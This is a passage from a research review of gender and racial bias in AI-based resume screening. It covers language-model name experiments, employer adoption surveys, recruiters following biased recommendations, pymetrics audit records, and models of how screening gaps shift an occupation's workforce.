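The team also tried to change the scores with instructions. Asking for gender neutrality made almost no difference. Telling the models to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, over seven times the 2.7 percent gap it might be meant to correct. Women's scores rose regardless of occupation, including in mostly female jobs, where women were already ahead. In the formula above, the instruction made *a* very large, although *b* was the term that needed correcting.

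### Job advertisements in India

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found a similar occupational pattern in six much smaller models. The Register (2025) lists them as Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Granite-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small enough for an employer to run on its own hardware. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) reports more than 40 million simulations, at least 120 for each job advertisement.

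Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi sorted the advertisements by the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's system for grouping jobs, and found that women received fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in female-associated ones. The models' general preference, *a*, varied widely even though the models were about the same size. Each model's average alone would have shown a strong preference for men in one model and for women in another, but not how their choices depended on the job.

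The pattern may come partly from the wording of the advertisements. An analysis of their language showed that the models' recommendations closely followed traditional gender stereotypes in the wording. A model that responds to such wording could choose men for mostly male jobs without having learned who holds them. If the wording is responsible, the outcome for applicants would be much the same, but a change in the workforce would affect the model's choices only once employers wrote their advertisements differently.

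Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also asked the models to act as recruiters with particular personality traits, or as historical figures. The models stereotyped less when playing less agreeable recruiters. The researchers link this to language models' general tendency to be agreeable, though it is not obvious why agreeableness would lead a model to pick men for engineering jobs. The result does at least show that the strength of the stereotyping depends on the prompt.

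This experiment is weak evidence about resume screening because it included no resumes. The models were given only the job and each applicant's gender, so they had to answer arbitrarily or from associations between the job and gender. They might rely on gender less if they could compare qualifications.

### Six occupations in Mexico

*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026, *Latin American Economic Review*) tested GPT-4o with resumes for six occupations: chief financial officer, software developer, truck driver, nurse, primary school teacher and cleaner. The resumes combined randomly chosen details typical of Mexico, including common names, employers from the country's 500 largest companies, and addresses in Mexico City, Guadalajara or Monterrey.

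For each occupation, the researchers made a second version of 2,350 resumes, changing only the first name and the stated gender. The model scored applicants from 1 to 10 in groups of ten, with decimals and ties allowed. The researchers shuffled the second versions into new groups so that a resume would not face the same competitors twice. Because each resume was compared with its own second version, differences in experience or schooling can't explain the results.

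The model scored resumes higher with a man's identity for truck driving and software development, and higher with a woman's for nursing and primary teaching. These four results fit a preference for the group that already predominates in the occupation. The exception was chief financial officer, a role that Cruz and colleagues describe as male-dominated, for which the model favored women.

GPT-4o also differed here from people in the same country. Cruz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mexican undergraduates ranked fictitious candidates, favoring men for financial manager and accountant and women for cleaning jobs. GPT-4o favored women for the top finance job, which suggests that it had not simply absorbed the local stereotype about finance. Its preference could reflect a norm about women in leadership learned in post-training, and it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding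 that post-trained models favored women more in better-paid occupations. However, GPT-4o favored men for software development, which is also well paid.

Six occupations are too few to settle the matter. If the direction of the gap in each occupation had nothing to do with who works there, at least four of these five occupations would still fit the pattern by chance 19 percent of the time (6 in 32). The evidence for the individual gaps is stronger than the evidence for a general rule. With 2,350 pairs, the experiment had over a 99 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, so even a very small gap could be statistically significant.

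The results for age also looked stereotyped. When the researchers changed only the reported age, older applicants did slightly worse in technical and physically demanding jobs and slightly better in caregiving ones. This makes it somewhat more likely that the model rated applicants by how well they fit a stereotype of the job, and that gender was one part of that stereotype.

### Results that do not follow workforce shares

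Another experiment, by Rozado, found that models favored the same group in almost every occupation. Wilson and Caliskan found no clear link between the group that embedding models favored and the group that predominates in the occupation, and Wang and colleagues found no clear link for post-trained models.

None of these results rules out workforce matching, not even Rozado's, in which women won 56.9 percent of the comparisons. If women won 62 percent in the most female professions and 52 percent in the most male ones, they would be ahead in all of them, but *b* would still be clearly positive. The one profession where women had no significant lead was carpentry, a trade with very few women. That may be relevant, but a single profession is weak evidence. It would help to compare women's lead with their workforce share across all 70 professions.

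Wang and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, and across more occupations than the other studies here, so their result is stronger evidence against matching. However, it could not show that post-training had removed the link found in the base models. Wilson and Caliskan's results point more clearly the other way, at least for women in engineering and human resources, but they tested embedding models, which don't generate answers, so those models' preferences may differ from a chatbot's.

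There is a little early evidence that models favor the group that already predominates in an occupation. In a Flemish experiment, Lippens found that GPT-3.5's gender bias appeared in gender-atypical roles, according to Rozado's summary.

### What could explain the conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Gender cue | What the model judged | Pattern across occupations |
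|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating inequality?* | Stated gender; names in a variation | Resumes that models wrote, scored | Follows workforce share |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | "Mr." or "Ms." | Job advertisements without resumes, one person chosen | Follows workforce share |
| Cruz and colleagues | Name and stated gender | Identical resumes, scored | Follows it in four occupations but not for chief financial officer |
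| Rozado | Name | Two resumes, one chosen | Women ahead almost everywhere |
| Wang and colleagues | Stated gender | Two resumes, one chosen | Women ahead on average, link to share uncertain |
| Wilson and Caliskan | First name | Resumes ranked by closeness to the job description | No clear match |

The type of task seems to me the most promising explanation. When models had to choose between two full resumes, they generally chose the woman. When they scored resumes, the average gap between men and women was small or changed direction with the occupation. Rozado's models showed the same difference between choosing and scoring. A forced choice may bring out a general preference for women that is large enough to outweigh any disadvantage in mostly male occupations. With scores, the general preference is close to zero, and the differences between occupations become visible.

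Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's experiment also forced models to choose between candidates, and the models still tended to favor the group that already predominates in an occupation. But they saw no resumes, so they had to rely mostly on their associations with the job. The amount of information models receive may therefore matter as much as whether they are forced to choose.

Whether gender is stated or implied explains less of the difference between studies. Gender was explicit in both *Automating inequality?* and Wang and colleagues' experiment, yet the patterns differed. Adding an explicit statement of gender slightly raised women's share of wins in Rozado's test, as one might expect if it triggered a norm against discrimination. But it seems to have had the opposite effect in the salary test with GPT-5.4, where women lost out when the prompt stated their gender but not when a name implied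 it.

Who wrote the resumes also affects the results. Part of the gap in *Automating inequality?* came from wording that the models chose for men and women, which could not happen in an experiment with fixed resumes. This can explain only part of the disagreement between studies, because the stated gender also had an effect when the team tested identical documents.

Differences between models are hard to separate from the other differences between the studies, because the studies rarely tested the same models. The Indian experiment used small models from 2024 and the Bocconi team mostly used large ones from 2025 and 2026, yet both found the occupational pattern, so it is not limited to one size or generation. Bot Mutiny notes that the Bocconi results varied by model. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the same models both score and choose from one fixed set of resumes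 for about a hundred occupations, once with names and once with stated gender.

I think it is more likely than not that many models favor women less in mostly male occupations than in mostly female ones, at least when they score applicants. I am much less sure that the difference is large enough to put women at a disadvantage to men in mostly male occupations when an employer asks a model to choose between two full resumes.

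### Race

Almost all of this evidence concerns gender. *Automating inequality?* and the Indian experiment did not vary race, and Cruz and colleagues varied only gender and age. Most of the experiments that did vary race either report an average over occupations or cover too few occupations to estimate how bias changes with a racial group's share of an occupation.

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Women make up almost none of the workers in some occupations and almost all in others, while no racial minority in the United States has anything like that range. The uncertainty in an estimate of *b* shrinks as the shares spread out:

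standard error of *b* ≈ *σ* / (√*n* × SD(*s*))

Here *σ* is the random variation in the results, *n* is the number of independent comparisons and SD(*s*) is the standard deviation of the workforce shares. Suppose the standard deviation across occupations were 30 points for women's share and 10 points for Black workers' share. Measuring the slope for race as precisely as the slope for gender would then take nine times as many comparisons.

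The few relevant results do not support the idea that models favor the racial group that already predominates in an occupation. The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested showed preferences that did not follow Black workers' share of each occupation, and Armstrong and colleagues' small experiment found a slight association in the opposite direction.

Pooled results can hide racial gaps just as they hide gender gaps. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports that earlier audits of the hiring platform pymetrics found no significant racial disparities because they looked at aggregate outcomes. A later, more detailed analysis found that about 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if they had passed at the same rate as those from the most-selected racial group for each position. The platform is a different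 kind of software from the language models covered here, and the figure doesn't show whether Asian applicants did worse in jobs where few Asian people work.

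## Evidence from real hiring: recruiters, applicants and deployed systems

Whether a model's preference changes who gets hired depends on how many employers screen with one and on what recruiters do with its recommendations.

### How many employers let software reject applicants

*The State of AI in HR 2026* is the best-documented survey. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, questioned HR staff for it in December 2025 and found that 39 percent of organizations used AI in HR and 27 percent used it for recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60 percent used AI in HR, compared with 33 percent of those with fewer than 100. These percentages are rough because SHRM did not weight the answers and gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

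SHRM counted AI of every kind. Common uses include interview scheduling and resume parsing, which copies details from a resume into a database without judging them. Presumably well under 27 percent of these employers use a language model to rank or reject applicants, but the survey doesn't measure that share.

Surveys of hiring managers give much higher figures. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports nearly 80 percent, from a 2026 survey of about 1,000 people by Resume Genius, a company that sells resume services. O'Bannon (2026), in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, gives 87 percent from a later Resume Genius report, in which screening applications was the most common use. These figures may differ from SHRM's because different people answered. HR departments know which tools they have bought, but a manager who pastes a few resumes into ChatGPT is also using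 AI, even if the company has bought no tool for it.

The surveys differ most on rejection. In the first Resume Genius survey, 6 percent of managers said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review, and 19 percent said that it screened out some candidates using rules set by people, so at most a quarter of managers gave either answer. But WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65 percent of respondents said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. The respondents were 1,000 US human resources employees, according to MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*.

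The two surveys may conflict partly because of their wording. A filter that drops everyone without a required license could count as automatic rejection in one and as a human rule in the other. MyPerfectResume also sells resume services, and both companies stand to gain if applicants worry about software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites an older survey as showing that 21 percent of companies reject applicants without human review, which is closer to Resume Genius's figure.

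Adoption figures close to 100 percent refer to automation of any kind. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 94 to 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use AI-based tools in recruitment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) states that over 90 percent of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Both papers cite a report from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so these numbers are little evidence of how many employers use language models. The often-repeated figure of "99 percent of Fortune 500 companies" should be read the same way.

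At most employers that screen with AI, a person probably still makes or confirms many of the rejections, so how that person responds to a biased recommendation matters a great deal.

### What people do with a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested this on US adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analyzed 1,526 decisions by 528 participants. For each decision, the participant read a short job description and had four minutes to pick three of five applicants to interview. Two applicants were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Their names and club memberships signaled their race. All four were men whose work histories other people had rated as similarly good. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision in which he was picked.

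Participants made their first decision without advice. For the next three, they also saw recommendations that the researchers had created and presented as AI output. Neutral advice recommended one White applicant and one from the other group. Strongly biased advice recommended only the two applicants from one group. For moderately biased advice, the researchers measured how often three embedding models favored White applicants on resumes for the same jobs, then used those rates or reversed them. Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

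The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked more White applicants than applicants from the other group.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favored White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favored White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Moderately favored the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Strongly favored the other group | 9% | 14% |

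People's choices followed the biased advice, whichever group it favored. Wilson and colleagues compared choices made with each kind of biased advic​e to those made with neutral advice and with no advice, and 13 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. Choices made with neutral advice did not differ significantly from those made with no advice.

TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* misdescribes the result. The participants were members of the public, not recruiters. The 90 percent figure is the chance that two of a participant's three picks came from the favored group, not the share of recommendations participants followed.

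This chance can be converted into a callback gap. Everyone in the analysis picked three of the four qualified applicants, so the result was always two from one group and one from the other. If *p* is the chance of a White majority, then:

White selection rate = (1 + *p*) / 2

other group's selection rate = (2 − *p*) / 2

callback gap = *p* − 0.5

For well-paid jobs, advice that strongly favored White applicants gives selection rates of about 95 percent for White applicants and 55 percent for the others, a ratio of 0.58. Moderately biased advice gives 87.5 and 62.5 percent, a ratio of 0.71. Both ratios would fail the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8, although no participant had to reject an applicant they considered better.

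The main reason for caution is that the participants' task differed from real recruiting. The four applicants were about equally good, so a participant had little to lose by letting the recommendation break the tie. A recruiter who can see that the model passed over a stronger applicant has a reason to disagree. Recruiters also have to work with the people they choose, or at least answer for them, and the participants did not. However, in an exploratory analysis, participants who reported more hiring experience were not noticeably more resistant to the recommendations, though probably few of them screened resumes for a living.

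Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Among those who called the recommendations poor, strong advice against White applicants for well-paid jobs still cut the chance of choosing a White majority by 45 percentage points. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, choices barely changed when strong bias matched a common stereotype, but shifted by an average of 49 points when it went against the stereotype. These participants may have recognized bias only when it was familiar. This matters because many recent language models favor women and Black applicants.

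The biases in this experiment were also much larger than most found in language models. Even the moderate advice favored White applicants in about three quarters of cases, while most of the racial gaps Gao and colleagues measured were about one percentage point or less. A recruiter looking at one shortlist couldn't see a gap that small, and so couldn't correct it. If recruiters follow recommendations for other reasons, such as saving time, a small preference would probably carry over to the shortlist mostly unchanged.

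Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research is inconsistent on whether people reduce or amplify a model's bias. They cite an experiment with 260 participants in which people relied less on recommendations favoring German or Turkish candidates once they noticed the bias.

### What working recruiters report

In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States between September and December 2025. All of them recruit for a living or play a large part in hiring, and 14 discussed using ChatGPT. Participants generally maintained that they made the decisions themselves and used AI only for minor work.

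Their descriptions of that work suggest that AI had a larger role. They used generative AI to write job qualifications, draw up criteria for judging interviews and summarize conversations with candidates. By the time a recruiter compared two people, a model might have influenced what the recruiter was looking for and the notes they relied on. A name experiment on a model's final recommendation would miss these earlier effects. The effects don't necessarily favor any group, and the interviews with recruiters can't show whether they did.

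Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI, because their managers expected it or because applicants were using it too. Some had come to distrust written applications and relied more on quick personal impressions. Surati and colleagues worry that this will increase bias. By making resumes less reliable, AI could push recruiters back toward the kind of judgment that name experiments on employers first called into question.

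The sample is small and selective. The researchers found most of their participants by messaging 560 people, and they interviewed only people who had used generative AI in hiring. Three participants withheld details because of company policy, and the rest described their own behavior from memory. The interviews are useful for learning where in the hiring process recruiters use models, but not for estimating how often they overrule them.

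### Field experiments on who applies and who scores well

AI can also change a workforce by changing who applies. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested this by advertising a real web developer job in the United States in late 2021 and early 2022. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some that AI software would evaluate the answers and told the rest that a hiring team would. The application process was otherwise the same.

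When applicants expected human evaluators, 52 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men completed the application. When they expected AI, 69 percent of the women and 48 percent of the men did. Women made up 22 percent of completed applications when applicants expected humans and 29 percent when they expected AI. The change in behavior was statistically significant, but the difference between those two shares was not (p = 0.11).

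If the shares are right, the effect is large compared with most screening biases. A screener would have to advance women at about 0.69 times the rate of men to bring their share back from 29 to 22 percent, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Avery and colleagues also conclude that the AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave fewer women still being considered than human evaluation did.

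The women may have responded this way because they expected less bias from AI than from people. In a separate survey of 129 people in the tech workforce, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a human evaluator than from AI. But the fieldwork ended before ChatGPT came out, and several years of news about biased hiring software may have changed what women expect. The effect also depends on applicants knowing that AI will judge them, and applicants whose resumes are run through a model often don't know this.

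In their second experiment, the same researchers asked 507 tech workers, 84 percent of whom had been involved in hiring, to rate 300 of the applicants. Each evaluator saw the interview answers and a short profile for two men and two women, and rated them from 0 to 100. When evaluators saw first names but no AI score, men averaged 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed the names, which is good evidence that the evaluators were responding to gender.

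Other evaluators saw the names along with a score from the AI tool, which rated men and women about equally. They rated men only 1.1 points higher, which was not a significant difference. Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI scores closed the gap. The gap was significant only without the scores, but this is weak evidence that the scores reduced it, because the two gaps could differ by chance. In the regressions, the gap was 3.0 points without the AI score and 0.4 with it. The difference of 2.6 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so it is not significant.

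The AI scores clearly had some influence on evaluators, whose average rating fell from 73 to 56 when they saw the tool's much lower scores. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that people shift their judgments toward AI output. It also suggests that the gender effect depends on the tool, and a tool that scored women lower might well have widened the gap.

Lippens cites an experiment closer to resume screening, by Pisanelli (2022), in which a simple language model screened resumes in a real hiring setting. The gender gap in interview invitations was almost two thirds smaller than when recruiters screened them. The model was probably much less capable than a current chatbot, so the result is better evidence of how biased the recruiters were than of how today's models would behave.

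A newer field experiment seems at first to contradict the earlier result on applications. In 2024, Avery and colleagues advertised three tech jobs and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Recorded interviews, in which applicants answer questions on a platform without an interviewer, cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points. Live interviews cut it by 17 points, though that group had only 94 people. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

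The earlier experiment changed only who would judge a set of written answers. The later one changed the form of the interview, and human recruiters rather than AI were to judge about half of the recorded interviews. Women may prefer an automated judge to a human one and still dislike talking to a camera, so an employer that introduces automated judging and recorded interviews together could end up with more or fewer women in its applicant pool.

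Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of applicants from racial groups other than White and Asian was over 7 points higher. Many recent name experiments found differences in the same direction, but this tool scored spoken answers, and the applicants differed in far more than their names.

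The researchers also looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn 12 months later. The AI's scores predicted who had found work and at what level at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did, which counts against the idea that the AI simply favored weaker candidates. However, most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool. If some of these applicants also applied to employers that used it, the scores could predict success partly because those employers used them to help decide whom to hire.

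### One vendor's records from 156 employers

The largest body of evidence from deployed software comes from pymetrics, the hiring platform whose pooled audits had found no significant racial disparities. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

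Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". The software was not a language model and did not use names or resumes.

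About 42 percent of applications fell below the cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues counted these as rejections, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and no employer could read them all. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers had no records of whom the employers interviewed or hired.

Because pymetrics trains its models on current employees, the workforce influences them directly rather than through labor statistics or ordinary writing. If people already in a job tend to play the company's games a certain way, the model learns to prefer applicants who play that way. The company tries to remove group differences before it deploys a model, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for seven models. Group differences could still appear after deployment if applicants differ from the people pymetrics tested the model on.

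The table shows results for applicants who reported their race. A position counts as having adverse impact on a group if that group fails the four-fifths rule when compared with the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant after correction.

| Group | Pass rate, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
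|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A quarter of all applications from Black applicants therefore went to positions with adverse impact against them, and 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If Black applicants to these positions had passed at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have passed. That is an average shortfall of 29 percentage points, far larger than any racial gap Gao and colleagues found in a language model.

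The pooled figures hide this because most positions had much smaller gaps. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for jobs through the same vendor, and a quarter of each group apply to positions where 36 percent of Black applicants and 64 percent of White applicants pass. In all the other positions, 58 percent of both groups pass. The pooled pass rates are then:

Black applicants: (90 + 435) / 1,000 = 52.5 percent

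White applicants: (160 + 435) / 1,000 = 59.5 percent

The pooled selection ratio is 0.88, above the four-fifths threshold, while the ratio in the affected positions is 0.56. No position here favors Black applicants, so the gaps don't cancel as the gender gaps in engineering and nursing do. Instead, pooling averages the large gaps with positions that have none. The lowest pooled ratio in the real data was 0.90, so an auditor who followed the four-fifths rule would have looked no further.

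Bommasani and colleagues argue that US guidelines call for testing each job separately. The official example for New York City's law on automated hiring tools appears to combine data from different positions and employers, which would allow jobs to be tested together.

Gender showed no comparable pattern. Under 2 percent of positions had adverse impact on women, and only one had adverse impact on men. Smaller gaps that vary by occupation, like those the Bocconi team found in language models, would rarely violate the four-fifths rule, so this result does not rule them out.

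These are differences between real applicants, so they don't isolate the effect of race the way randomly assigned names do. The researchers could not test whether the games predicted good work. Adverse impact alone also does not make a screening method illegal. Only about 40 percent of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions with too few known cases, and they expect their counts to be too low as a result.

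### How shared software makes rejections cluster

Someone who applies to four employers might expect four separate judgments. If each rejected 42 percent of applicants independently, about 3 percent of people would fail at all four:

0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03

In the pymetrics records, 10 percent of the people who applied to exactly four positions failed at all of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, failed at all ten. If the decisions had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

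Two features of the system make rejections cluster on the same applicants. Some employers used the same model, so anyone who applied to two of them received identical scores, though few people did. More often the models differed but used the same information. The platform stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application the person made during that time.

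Applying to more positions lowers the risk of being rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 sampled applicants through 495 of the models, and the least successful applicant passed 52. When the researchers limited each applicant to positions that similar applicants had tried, it took 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. However, 84 percent of people applied to only one position through the platform.

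The software doesn't cause all of this clustering. Some applicants are weaker than others, and ten careful recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same people. As evidence that clustering is not normal in hiring, Bommasani and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by different employers closely matched the pattern that independent decisions would produce. But the applicants in that experiment were fictitious, and their resumes were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore can't show how much clustering would remain if human recruiters judged the real pymetrics applicants.

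Language models could produce the same problem, because many employers rely on a handful of developers. Bone and colleagues' finding that post-trained models often reject the same applicants supports this possibility. Unlike stored game scores, though, resumes differ from one application to the next. The effect on an occupation's workforce depends largely on whether the shared rejections fall more heavily on one group. A Black applicant rejected by one employer's software can find the same work elsewhere only if other employers' software produces a different result.

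### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of these studies measured who worked in an occupation before and after its employers began screening with language models. The recommendation experiment ended with a shortlist, and the pymetrics records end with a recommendation. The 2024 field experiment on interviews comes closest because the researchers followed applicants for a year, but they recorded how each person fared in the labor market as a whole, not whether the makeup of any employer's staff or any occupation had changed.

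To measure such a change, researchers would need to know when each employer adopted a model, whom it then hired and who left. US companies with at least 100 employees report the makeup of their workforce to the government every year, but those reports don't record which screening software the companies use. Lawsuits such as the one against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, may reveal some of the missing records.

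Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't could mislead, because large companies adopt AI more often and may hire differently for other reasons. Researchers would need to follow similar employers that adopted AI at different times and track which model each one used. Even a real effect could take years to show, because an occupation replaces only part of its workforce each year.

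## How a screening gap would change an occupation over time

The size of the change depends on who applies, how differently the screener treats the groups, and how often jobs fall vacant. Simple arithmetic with these factors can give a rough estimate, even without a before-and-after comparison of workforces.

### From a selection ratio to a workforce share

Let *a* be women's share of the applicants, and let *r* be the selection ratio of women to men. If interviewers then treat everyone on the shortlist alike, women's share of new hires is:

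*h* = *ar* / (*ar* + 1 − *a*)

Suppose employers refill a fraction *d* of the jobs each year, men and women leave at the same rate, and the occupation stays the same size. If women's workforce share is *S* this year, next year it will be:

(1 − *d*)*S* + *dh*

In a hypothetical occupation, women are 20 percent of both workers and applicants, screening selects them at 0.95 times the rate of men, and 10 percent of jobs are refilled each year. Women's share of hires is then 0.19/0.99, or 19.2 percent, and their share of the workforce falls toward that level. The remaining gap shrinks by 10 percent a year, so women's share of the workforce is 19.9 percent after one year and halfway to 19.2 percent after about 6.6 years. Such a slow change would be hard to detect in a national labor survey.

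A preference for women would raise their share of the workforce by the same process. At a ratio of 1.13, the average Wang and colleagues found for post-trained models, their share would rise toward 22 percent. The racial gaps found in most newer models would change the workforce less. If 46 percent of applicants pass and Black names lead by 0.7 percentage points, the ratio is about 1.015. Assuming Black workers make up 13 percent of applicants, their share of the workforce would rise to 13.2 percent.

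Faster turnover would bring women's share to its final level sooner without changing that level. If employers refilled 30 percent of jobs a year, the share would get halfway there in about two years. The final level would change if women and men left at different rates. If 12 percent of women and 10 percent of men left each year, women's share would settle at 17.2 percent even with a fair screener, a larger drop than the 0.95 ratio produces.

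The effect of adopting a model also depends on what it replaces. Suppose human recruiters had been advancing a group at 0.92 times the rate of others, which matches the contact rates for Black applicants in Kline and colleagues' experiment. If that group made up 20 percent of applicants, it would have settled at 18.7 percent of the workforce. A model that advanced the group at 0.95 times the rate of others would raise that to 19.2 percent, even though it is also biased against the group.

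The effect of a screening gap also depends on how closely interviewers agree with the screening model. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) models a firm whose algorithm draws up a shortlist from which a manager hires. If the algorithm's scores are unrelated to the manager's, requiring equal selection of men and women for the shortlist also balances the hires. If the scores agree perfectly, the requirement has no effect on the hires. By the same reasoning, a small penalty that removes only the weakest applicants from a long shortlist might keep few of them from getting a job, because a manager who agreed with the ranking would not have hired them anyway.

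### Why the cutoff matters

A model's selection ratio depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose men's and women's scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but women's average is 0.05 standard deviations lower. The table shows the results at four cutoffs, with women again making up 20 percent of applicants.

| Men who pass | Women who pass | Callback gap, men ahead | Selection ratio | Women's eventual workforce share |
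|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% | 0.9 points | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 2.0 points | 0.96 | 19.4% |
| 10% | 9.15% | 0.85 points | 0.92 | 18.6% |
| 1% | 0.87% | 0.13 points | 0.87 | 17.9% |

Women are 4 percent less likely than men to pass when half of the men pass, and about 13 percent less likely when 1 percent of the men do. The difference grows because a bell curve thins out quickly at the top, so a small shift in scores removes a larger fraction of the people above a high cutoff. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 2 to about 0.13, so an audit that reported only percentage points would miss the effect at the strictest cutoff, which changes the workforce most.

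Avery and colleagues found a similar pattern in field data when they combined AI's effects on who applied for their web developer job and on how evaluators rated the applicants. AI raised women's representation by 30 percent at the 50th percentile of evaluated applicants and by 160 percent at the 90th.

The figures for strict cutoffs can change a lot with small changes in the spread of scores or the cutoff. If women's scores were also 3 percent more spread out than men's, 1.05 percent of women would pass the strictest cutoff, a higher rate than men's despite women's lower average. Tied scores, like those in Lippens's experiment, can also make the ratio jump when an employer moves the cutoff by one point.

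### When applicants respond to the workforce

The calculations so far have held the applicant pool fixed while the workforce changed. That assumption matters most in occupations with very few women. In such occupations, women's pass rate in the Bocconi team's simulated filter was 4.8 percentage points below men's. Suppose 50 percent of men pass. Then 45.2 percent of women do, and the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.904. Suppose also that women start at 5 percent of the workforce and employers still refill 10 percent of jobs a year.

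With a fixed applicant pool, women are 5 percent of applicants and about 4.5 percent of hires every year, so their share of the workforce levels off at about 4.5 percent.

Now suppose women's share of applicants always matches their share of the workforce, perhaps because people hear about jobs from friends who do them or avoid jobs where they would stand out. Once women fall to 4.9 percent of the workforce, they are also 4.9 percent of applicants, and the screener cuts their share of hires further. Their share of the workforce reaches about 4.2 percent after 20 years and keeps falling, although it would take about 75 years to halve.

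Applicants might also respond partly. Let *k* be the fraction of any change in the workforce share that appears in the applicant pool, so that *k* is 0 for a fixed pool and 1 for a pool that mirrors the workforce. When a group's share is small, its eventual relative loss is approximately:

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rk*)

The screener's direct effect appears in the numerator of this fraction, and the feedback in the denominator. The table gives women's share of the workforce for four values of *k*, calculated without the approximation.

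| Response of applicants, *k* | After 20 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 0.9 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

If applicants respond only partly to changes in the workforce, the loop settles, because each fall in a group's share of the workforce causes a smaller fall in its share of applicants. The group's share keeps falling only if *k* is about 1 or more. Watching an occupation for a decade or two would not reveal whether its loop will settle, because a loop that will settle at 2.5 percent and one that will never settle look the same after 20 years. A preference for women can also keep raising their share. With a ratio of 1.13 and a pool that mirrors the workforce, an occupation with 20 percent women would reach about 24 percent after 20 years and keep rising past one half.

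These long projections hold the screener's bias constant, which is unrealistic when developers replace their models every few months. Over three years, the 0.904 ratio would lower women's share only from 5 to 4.9 percent, whether or not applicants responded, and the next model might favor women. The same problem affects a well-known simulation of promotion by Martell and colleagues, which suggested that a small bias in performance ratings could greatly reduce the number of women at the top of an organization. *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) replicated the simulation and found that the result required decades of typical promotion cycles and an average rating difference that never changed.

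### What applicants do when a model will judge them

The response *k* concerns how applicants react to a changed workforce. Applicants may also react to the screener itself, and experiments on this more direct response have had conflicting results.

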